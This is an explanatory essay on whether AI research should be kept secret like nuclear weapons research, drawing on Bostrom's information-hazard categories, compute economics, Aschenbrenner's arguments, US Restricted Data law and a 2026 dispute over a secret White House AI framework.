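# How AI research hazards differ from nuclear and biological information hazards

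## What an information hazard is, and what bombs, pathogens and AI models are made from

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Nuclear physics is the standard example. Physicists began withholding results on their own initiative, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a proposal for regulating AI research, dates this civilian secrecy to some years before the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Biology has a looser tradition. Its researchers normally publish, and they have debated whether to do so mainly when a particular experiment frightened people. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) also developed with open publication, and the worry that some of its findings are comparably dangerous is fairly recent.

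Some people ask why AI researchers cannot withhold dangerous findings as physicists and biologists have. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds AI compared with nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that they disagree, particularly about secrecy. Biologists have withheld fewer results than their reputation suggests. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists can restrict dissemination, but the conference mostly set safety conditions for experiments.

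### Recipes, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the "dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information. The information has to be true, so propaganda and bad medical advice don't count. A blueprint in a locked safe is already a hazard if somebody might get it out, because potential dissemination is enough. The paper catalogues harms and does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist.

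His catalogue sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in AI is the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that anyone who obtains the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can immediately run or modify it without doing any research of their own.

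An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's examples are the idea of using fission to make a bomb and the idea of breeding antibiotic resistance into bacteria in the laboratory. The idea alone may be enough guidance for someone suitably prepared. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because it shows rivals that the effort is worth making. In August 1945 the whole world saw that an atomic bomb works.

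For AI, a good example is the reasoning model, a model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the concept among the insights that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Denain and Wu (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, makes the more general point that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning that something is possible. The line between idea and recipe is also less clear in AI than in weapons work, because some AI techniques are short enough to explain in a few sentences of ordinary conversation, and describing the idea then also gives the recipe.

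Bostrom adds the attention hazard: pointing at a potent possibility can raise the risk even when the facts are already public, since it spares an adversary the search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give a grim historical case. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful and started its own programme. AI researchers have begun to apply the concept to themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far AI models help beginners with biology problems, carries a statement in which the researchers call their own result an attention hazard. They published anyway, leaving out operational detail, on the reasoning that concealment would hold back governance and access controls. (Bostrom's remaining forms of transfer,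 which concern role models, social signals and vivid presentation, matter much less for weapons or AI.)

The catalogue also sorts hazards by whom they hurt and how. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens somebody who threatens us, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a rival, who may intend no harm. A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates capabilities that can go badly for everyone, through accident or widespread abuse, even if there is no existing contest. Bostrom put the work of the early atomic physicists in this category, along with future biotechnology and AI. He also described a separate "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the threat comes from the cognitive abilities of the program itself, which a blueprint does not have.

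### What each of them takes to make

Discussions of this subject often use the terms "dual use" and "tacit knowledge". Knowledge or tools are dual use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Lewis and colleagues note that an apparently benign discovery, such as how a common drug works, could help someone trying to stop the drug from working, while an alarming discovery may do good by prompting countermeasures. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, a novice baker can follow a bread recipe faithfully and still produce a hard, dense loaf.

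Building a fission weapon requires an understanding of how certain heavy atoms split and set off a chain reaction. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the first bomb test came in 1945, so the basic science was available for years before anyone had a weapon. The rest of the knowledge covers designing the device and producing the material that goes into it. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies passed on both the design of the plutonium bomb and information about enrichment. The work also takes a large workforce of skilled physicists, chemists, metallurgists and machinists, and an industrial plant to make the fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. The result is a single bomb, and a second one needs more fissile material. The Federation of American Scientists, describing the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, traces the question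 of how much information contributes to building a bomb back to the Manhattan Project or shortly before. Lewis and colleagues answer in part that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors can build nuclear weapons.

Unlike bombs, most dangerous pathogens occur naturally. The relevant knowledge includes an organism's genetic sequence and an understanding of how it spreads and causes disease, and a surprising amount of it is public. Bostrom noted in 2011 that anyone could look up the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, at a time when machines for synthesising DNA were steadily improving. The barriers to misusing this knowledge are far lower than in the nuclear case, but Lewis and colleagues note that misuse still requires money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge. They add that information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless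 in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the means to use it. Hospitals and universities already have most of the equipment. The finished product is small and, if it is a living microbe or a virus, it multiplies.

The skill barrier in biology may be getting lower. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that people with limited training in the biosciences could perform at or above expert level with help from large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). But the tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, so the result is weaker evidence about what the same people could do in a laboratory, where the work depends more on tacit knowledge.

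The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a frontier AI model in stages. They first collect and clean the data, an immense body of text, images and other material. They then feed it to a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections, which are called weights. This first round of training, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further rounds, called post-training, refine the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

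Most of the physical side of this is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, values a cluster of 100,000 such chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. The cluster needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Developers use such a cluster for a limited time on any single model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. In estimating the cost of two Chinese companies' models, Denain and Wu assume that a chip runs at 15 to 35 per cent of its peak speed in pre-training and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million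 and $560 million and occupy 100,000 chips for about five to eleven weeks. The cost estimate is rough, since newer chips would lower it and reinforcement learning, the reward-and-penalty part of post-training, would raise it by using chips less efficiently.

The knowledge that goes into a model consists largely of algorithmic insights, which are ideas and techniques that make AI training or use more effective and are separate from any one model's weights. Examples include the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, and better ways of filtering data or making a trained model answer faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2¹·⁵), which they round to three. Developers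 were also increasing the compute they put into frontier training about fivefold a year, so the effective compute behind the best models grew roughly fifteenfold a year.

As a result, the compute needed for any given level of AI capability keeps shrinking. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a developer in 2026 could spend single-digit millions of dollars to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Frontier models keep getting more expensive, so it matters a good deal whether the concern is the best model in the world or last year's. Nobody has identified a minimum amount of compute for a given capability that is comparable to the minimum amount of fissile material physics requires for a bomb.

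Skill in AI development lies partly in knowing which experiments to run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only around 10 per cent going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on things like trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 23 and 12 per cent on final runs. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, somebody who already knows should be able to do the job for much less. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. If it is right, lagging companies should spend proportionally more on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

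A finished AI model is a file of weights. Copying it costs almost nothing, although running it still takes chips. Some companies publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Gibbons quotes two writers who find no nuclear equivalent to releasing a usable, improvable capability to the general public. Insights are harder to locate than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights let a thief use one particular model, whereas a stolen insight helps the thief build the next several.

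### Three positions on secrecy

Some people want the state to guard AI research like weapons research by classifying the sensitive parts, clearing the people who work on them and dividing the knowledge into need-to-know compartments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses the Atomic Energy Act as its model. This American law classifies nuclear weapons design information by default (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026), in a legal category called Restricted Data. Other proposals call for openness instead. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan under which the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research. Advocates of selective disclosure would give dangerous findings to the people who can use them for protection while limiting wider release. Biologists have tried this with mixed results, most famously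 in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Classifying AI research by subject works only if someone can separate the dangerous part from the useful part, which is doubtful for a technology so thoroughly dual-use. It also matters whether a shortage of chips can stop people who already have the knowledge, as a shortage of fissile material stops most would-be bomb makers. If rivals rediscover an insight within months, secrecy delays them only briefly, and the delay may be even shorter if they can steal the insight or work it out from a product on sale. Commercial AI staff change employers and talk to each other in ways that cleared weapons scientists could not, so the same rules might not restrain them.

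Secrecy also raises the question of whom to keep a finding from. Keeping it from a hostile state is different from keeping it from every competitor, though a company may have its own reasons for confusing the two. The research might also endanger the laboratory doing it, and hiding the results from outsiders would not reduce that danger. The people who would have to defend against a dangerous capability may also need to know a lot about how it works.

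## The case for guarding AI research like weapons research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for weapons-style secrecy in AI in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before the end of the decade, and he called it "the most powerful weapon mankind has ever created". On that view, ordinary company security is plainly inadequate. Aschenbrenner thought the AI laboratories were probably less secure than "a random defense contractor making bolts".

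### Weights, insights and a lead

He wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic insights, which he called "algorithmic secrets." He granted that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China. He worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could use copies of it to develop better models, and an American lead of years would vanish.

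He thought insights were more urgent to protect because researchers were already working out the ones that AGI would need. He estimated that efficiency was improving by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. At that rate, two years of exclusive insights would be worth ten times as much compute, and four years a hundred times as much. He also guessed that American export controls had raised Chinese companies' compute costs by a factor of perhaps three, so by his figures one year of leaked insights would cancel the effect of the controls. This calculation assumes that the rival makes no discoveries of its own.

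Aschenbrenner expected China to spend billions on stealing AI research once it took AGI seriously. He cited known intelligence operations, including the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government. AI companies were poorly protected against such efforts. By its own account, Google DeepMind stood at level 0 on a security scale where level 4 gives a company some chance against the most capable states. According to an indictment he quotes, a Google employee took AI code out of the company by pasting it into a notes app and saving the notes as PDFs.

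The argument is also about safety. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months at the critical moment making sure its systems do what people intend, whereas one with a lead of one or two months would have "no room at all to get safety right". This part of the argument probably appeals most to people who worry more about AI itself than about China. But the scheme doesn't require the leading country to use its lead that way.

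Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to hold security clearances and work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks. He thought only the state could do this, since a company can't threaten leakers with prison. He cited a security specialist's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights from a company that had done everything a private company can to protect them. He also thought secrecy was feasible, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep similar secrets, although an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation.

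He answered the complaint that all this would slow research by saying that it is better to work at 90 per cent of the speed and keep the results as a national advantage than to have no advantage. That is true, but it compares perfect secrecy with instant and total theft. If rivals would otherwise get only some of the insights, or get them late, secrecy might not be worth the 10 per cent loss of speed.

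Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite looked suitable for a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but agreed. German physicists also tested graphite, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says the mistake doomed the German bomb. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, tells the same story but concludes only that the German effort "might have been significantly different" had the Germans seen the American result. Quist also describes a drawback of the secrecy. American journals carried so little nuclear physics in 1940 and 1941 that a Soviet specialist concluded the United States had made the subject secret.

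Aschenbrenner warned that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. It is hard to say whether he was right, because successful spying usually stays secret. But he had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the crucial secrets, and outsiders could easily notice the idea of the reasoning model, which came out of such work, without any spying.

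The American government has since moved partway towards his position. In a memorandum of June 2026, the president told defence and intelligence officials to help protect frontier models from theft and copying, but only with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The memorandum's explicit concern was distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs without needing access to the laboratory.

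A week later the Commerce Department went much further, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls such controls unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found the legal basis odd, because the department had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries and applied it to all foreigners. The order lasted 18 days, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records its end on 30 June. As reported, both measures concern finished models, and neither makes AI research secret.

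### How Restricted Data works

A law that made AI research secret would probably borrow from nuclear secrecy law. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left basic nuclear science free and controlled only the related technical information, but Quist recounts that the drafters found the line between the two too hard to draw. The final version covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. The 1954 Act that replaced it explicitly added weapon design.

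Anything within that definition is Restricted Data from the moment somebody produces it, whereas an ordinary secret becomes secret only when an official classifies it. In principle, the government's only power over Restricted Data's status is to release it. This "born secret" doctrine applies to private work too. A physicist at home can lawfully derive Restricted Data and then commit an offence by showing it to a friend, and might lack the clearance needed to keep it.

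In practice the government has mostly made requests rather than given orders, and people have mostly complied. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium at the commission's request. Quist found one lawsuit against a publisher who refused, the *Progressive* magazine case of 1979. Since 1998 the energy secretary or deputy secretary has had to make any decision to classify private work personally and in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes. The Federation of American Scientists, which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable", says it was most recently used that year.

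Access depends on clearance. Under the 1946 Act, the FBI had to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the commission could let that person see Restricted Data. The civilian scientists who ran the wartime research council had already adopted compartments, and Quist thinks they did so to convince the military that scientists could keep a secret.

The 1954 Act loosened the system because industry wanted to build reactors. The commission created a limited clearance alongside the full one, and from 1955 it gave companies permits to use Restricted Data in their business. Congress also changed the test for releasing information, from no adverse effect on security to no "undue risk". The AI industry already exists, so a classification law would face this commercial pressure from the start.

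The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data are heavy. In 1946 a jury could recommend death for someone who passed it on in order to injure the United States, a penalty Congress removed in 1969. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* now sets a penalty of up to life in prison for disclosure with intent to injure the country or help a foreign country, and up to ten years for someone who only had "reason to believe" the disclosure would do either. A separate section sets a fine of up to $12,500 for disclosure to an unauthorised person.

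### Applying the model to AI

Some AI output may already fall under the Act. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. In their view, if a company keeps the model's weights private, perhaps only the outputs would be secret, because the company can filter what the model tells people. Filtering is extremely difficult once anyone can download the weights, and if users can retrieve the information from them, the weights themselves might be "born secret".

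The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who is "about to" break the law, so the government could in theory block a release in advance. Zhang and Henderson quote Anthropic's public warnings about nuclear and other weapons risks and suggest that such statements could help to show that a developer had reason to expect harm. Their reading of the law relies heavily on the *Progressive* ruling, which binds no other court. Their reading also covers only nuclear information that comes out of a model, not the techniques for building the model. They end by doubting that restricting information is the right tool and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

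Keeping AI techniques secret would require a new law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that if chips are the new fissile material, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science", and outlines what such a law might look like. Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and anyone who published it would face consequences like those for leaking other classified information. A licensing system would also cover finished models.

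The main obstacle they see is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. People write, read and discuss training algorithms, so courts would probably treat them as protected speech. Weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses them number by number, so they probably aren't protected. This is a problem for anyone who wants to classify research, because the algorithms that classification is meant to keep secret have the strongest constitutional protection.

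A ban on publishing research would also be a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Nuclear officials could point to a bomb that had destroyed cities. Mark and Scher concede that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers when they wrote, and that courts might not accept a speculative risk, however large.

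Federal rulemaking can also be slow. Mark and Scher say a major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 more days in final review, for a total of as much as eight months. On the estimate that RAND cites, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved in about that time. Some exemptions exist for military matters, and Congress could waive most of the remaining requirements, as Mark and Scher urge.

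### Which thieves secrecy can stop

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They list model weights and research ideas as the core information to protect, but they call security that could withstand a superpower "implausible".

One reason they give is that closing every route a determined state might use to reach the research could take years of extreme effort. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. Removing these researchers would send their talent abroad, and the companies would have to move whoever remained to an isolated site. They also expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance in AI, and they think such a lockdown would raise the risk of escalation.

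So Hendrycks and colleagues aim only to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might release a model because they believe in open access. Stopping terrorists takes a security level of about 1.5 on the scale Aschenbrenner used, and he wanted 4. The targets differ partly because he thought a long lead would improve safety, while Hendrycks and colleagues think that trying to be the only country with capable AI is itself dangerous. They worry less about a rival state holding a copy of the weights than about a public release, which nobody can reverse.

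Some of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose are simple. They want companies to require a second proof of identity at login, close the blinds during internal presentations and give access to weights only to staff who need it. They also want governments to share what they know about hackers and about dismissed employees who posed a high risk, and countries to agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Insiders motivated by ideology are hard to guard against because they already have legitimate access. Hendrycks and colleagues want the law changed so that companies can run more rigorous background checks, which would apply part of the nuclear clearance system to AI.

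### The nuclear record

The most concrete evidence for weapons-style secrecy is that nuclear weapons have spread little. Mark and Scher count nine nuclear-armed states and know of no widely publicised report of a non-state group with a bomb. They claim only that the success of Restricted Data "may be indirect".

The obvious objection to crediting secrecy is that bomb material was also scarce. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told a Senate committee in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been the hardest task, and that building the bomb was easier once he had it. The 1946 Act made all fissionable material in the country government property and barred the commission from giving any applicant enough of it for a weapon. Because secrecy and material control began together under this law, it is hard to tell from the record since then which of them limited the spread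 of nuclear weapons.

Events after 1954 give some support to the objection. The United States began helping other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards to keep the nuclear material out of weapons. It also released a great deal of nuclear information, yet no terrorist group built a nuclear bomb. This is imperfect evidence, however, because the important details of weapon design stayed secret throughout.

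Mark and Scher accept that nuclear engineering needs materials the public can't get and that AI development may not. They take this as a reason for more secrecy, because if the physical barriers are lower, protection depends more on a robust classification scheme. That scheme would also have to work in a field where, as they point out, anyone with a personal computer can share the research and start using it.

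## The case against weapons-style secrecy for AI

Much of the case against weapons-style secrecy draws on the history of nuclear secrecy. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives three conditions for a secret worth keeping: others are unlikely to discover it independently, its harmful uses are large relative to its beneficial ones, and someone can control it effectively.

Details of a warhead's construction do fairly well on these tests. Few people outside the weapons laboratories are looking for them, they have hardly any civilian use, and the people who know them hold clearances. Critics think most AI research fails all three tests. Many companies and universities are working on the same problems, so if one withholds an insight, another will probably find it. A better training method makes nearly every use of AI cheaper, and most of those uses are harmless. Techniques are hard to control because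 the people who know them can talk about them or leave for a competitor. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2022 study Hatz reviews, expects that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as wartime Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner hopes for.

The conditions for secrecy are much harder to meet for algorithmic insights than for model weights. Nobody will rediscover a particular set of weights, and a company can at least try to secure them. Wellerstein has been cautious about AI. In his response to the reviews of his book in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), he names AI among the fields where people now argue about secrecy and says that nuclear history has no simple answers for those fields.

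### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics, tried to explain to readers of *The Progressive* how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key design concept with Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland had no clearance or access to Restricted Data, but his drawings were accurate enough that the government took him, his editors and the publisher to federal court.

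In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that stopped *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article. He thought that wrongly allowing publication, which might contribute to thermonuclear war, would be worse than wrongly blocking it, which would seriously curtail press freedom. The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

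Until the government sued, a reader could have dismissed the drawings as an amateur's guess. The lawsuit confirmed that Morland was close, and Wilson asks whether the government had itself inadvertently leaked the secret. In Bostrom's terms, officials created an attention hazard while trying to prevent a data hazard. An official who ordered AI researchers to withdraw a paper would run the same risk, because the order would show which of many thousands of papers was worth reading.

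Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that an agency once sent him two copies of the same classification guide, which two officials had censored differently. By combining the copies, he could sometimes read the whole text, though the missing parts were mostly boring. He also found that people inside the secrecy system are bad at judging what outsiders already know, and may guard things that are on Wikipedia. That problem would probably be worse in AI, because so much of the research began in the open.

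Still, the *Progressive* case is weaker evidence against secrecy than it may look. Morland got the idea 28 years after Teller and Ulam, and he had help from people who worked on the weapons. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by then. A reader who understood the concept still had to do nearly all the engineering, and needed an industrial plant for it. Trying out an AI technique reconstructed from open papers may take only a programmer and some rented chips. So if outsiders can assemble AI secrets the same way, each success will matter more than Morland's did.

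### Why secrecy outlasts its reasons

The reasons for nuclear secrecy changed repeatedly. According to Wellerstein, in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Szilard first wanted to stop Nazi scientists from thinking about chain reactions. Officials then hid the Manhattan Project from Congress to keep it from being shut down, and from Japan so that the bomb would be a surprise. After the war the reason was the Soviet Union, and later it was proliferation and terrorism. Wellerstein thinks institutions keep secrecy going, because it is very hard to undo once an organisation exists to enforce it.

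Wellerstein described to D'Agostino how secrets accumulate even when officials act sensibly. Suppose an official has to decide whether to release one technical fact. Releasing it might slightly improve solid-state physics, but in the worst case it might help a terrorist or a hostile government. Release is permanent, so it seems sensible to wait a couple of years. Wellerstein says this "isn't bad logic" for any single fact. But decades of such decisions produce an enormous collection of secrets, most of which probably don't matter much. An office that classified AI techniques would face the same choice each time, although the benefits of release would often be larger.

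According to Wilson, the scientists who ran wartime nuclear secrecy saw its most severe restrictions as temporary, and J. Robert Oppenheimer argued for focusing more on nuclear materials than on documents. Wellerstein estimates that about three people wrote the Restricted Data clause and about seven set the guidelines for the whole classification system. After the Cold War, activists won some openness. The government disclosed that it had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests, and that researchers in the 1940s had carried out radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent. Officials soon reasserted secrecy, citing non-proliferation. The one lesson Wellerstein is willing to offer newer fields, including AI, is that secrecy systems are "easier to create than to un-create".

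Wellerstein also thinks secrecy has made nuclear policy worse. During the war, it kept people who would normally have asked questions out of the project. Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of the bomb after Stalin did. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* quotes Vannevar Bush, one of the project's scientific administrators, telling President Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to defend a funding request before a congressional committee. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* reports Wellerstein's view that Congress was in a way a bigger threat to the project than foreign spies, because it could have cut off the money.

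In peacetime the number of bombs was secret. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, avoided writing it down even in a document for the president, and recited it from memory. Most Americans didn't know how large the stockpile later became. Wellerstein complains that experts still decline to discuss the president's authority to use nuclear weapons because they assume too much of it is secret, although plenty of information is public. A small number of people with clearances are left to make the decisions. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that this contributed to the size of the stockpile. That is a plausible judgement for a historian to make, but he has also said that he finds it hard to separate the large-scale effects of secrecy from other historical forces.

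Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied early attempts to put nuclear technology under international control, make a similar argument about AI. According to Hatz, they think secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons the Baruch Plan, the American control proposal of 1946, lost support. If secrecy damaged deliberation about AI in the same way, a government deciding what to do about a dangerous model might never hear from the people best able to point out its mistakes.

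### The secret White House framework

A dispute in 2026 gave the critics a current example. On 2 June the president ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, but a few days later the administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that the public did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models.

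Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president on 9 September to ask for the framework to be published. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could help the large companies capture their regulator and entrench their own models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts of it.

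The complaint about open-source developers is weaker than the one about small companies with closed models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models, so a company that releases its weights openly may have nothing to comply with. A small company with a closed model can't tell whether it is near the threshold. Even companies that have read the framework might not be sure, because Axios's sources said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The letter describes how secrecy may affect the market but names no company that has already suffered. Semafor found a more practical worry in the industry, that companies that hadn't been briefed might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

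The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of having used regulation to set companies against one another, and says the public should not have to trust the administration blindly. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*).

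This dispute is about secret rules rather than secret research. There is a reasonable case for hiding a safety test's questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The June order allows the government to classify the benchmarking process, but publishing the definition of a covered model would not spoil the test. A law that classified AI techniques could favour incumbents much more than secret rules, because companies with cleared staff could keep using methods that their competitors were not allowed to read about.

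### A technology in general use

Another objection is that AI is too widespread and has too many uses for a system designed around bombs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology is also dual-use but point out that it has a fairly hard line between peaceful and military work. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries aim to keep them on the peaceful side of that line. AI has no equivalent line, because the same model that helps a business write mass emails can also write disinformation.

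The industry is also mostly private. According to a count cited by Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments built two. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, but an openly released model can spread at once, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should focus on behaviour. Their precedents include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other without limiting the ships themselves.

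The count of 51 models overstates how hard secrecy would be. Only a few companies train models at the frontier, and a classification scheme could begin with them. Klyman and Piliero also concede that governments can restrict the chips needed to build the most advanced models. Their objection is strongest against attempts to recall knowledge or models already in general use.

Hatz acknowledges that the two technologies differ in these ways but argues that comparing them can still be useful. Writers in the 43 works reviewed often use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. Some borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the theory of arms races with models of patent races and found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Others cite the radical proposals for nuclear control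 made in the 1940s to make ambitious ideas about AI respectable enough to discuss. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI.

I find no reason in this answer to copy the Atomic Energy Act, however.

Her review responds to people who want to drop the comparison, and it leaves open whether weapons-style secrecy would work. It also included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so nearly all their writers presumably thought the comparison worth making. The sample can show how the analogy helps people, but it is poor evidence of how often the analogy misleads them.

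### What a temporary secret is worth

The best reply in defense of secrecy is that even partial or temporary secrecy can be worthwhile. In Wellerstein's account of the nuclear version, secrecy may not stop a country from getting the bomb, but if it adds time or expense, diplomats have longer to work. He told D'Agostino that this isn't "a crazy argument", though evidence for it is hard to establish. In The National Interest he is more doubtful, and says it's unclear that secrecy does much more than slow things down a little.

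Some of his doubts about nuclear secrets may not apply to AI. He thinks those secrets are overrated because written information is rarely enough to build a bomb without practical skill and a huge industrial effort. He makes an exception for computer viruses, because the code is the finished technology. Model weights are much more like a virus than a bomb blueprint, so keeping them from a thief for even a year could be worth more than doing the same with a blueprint.

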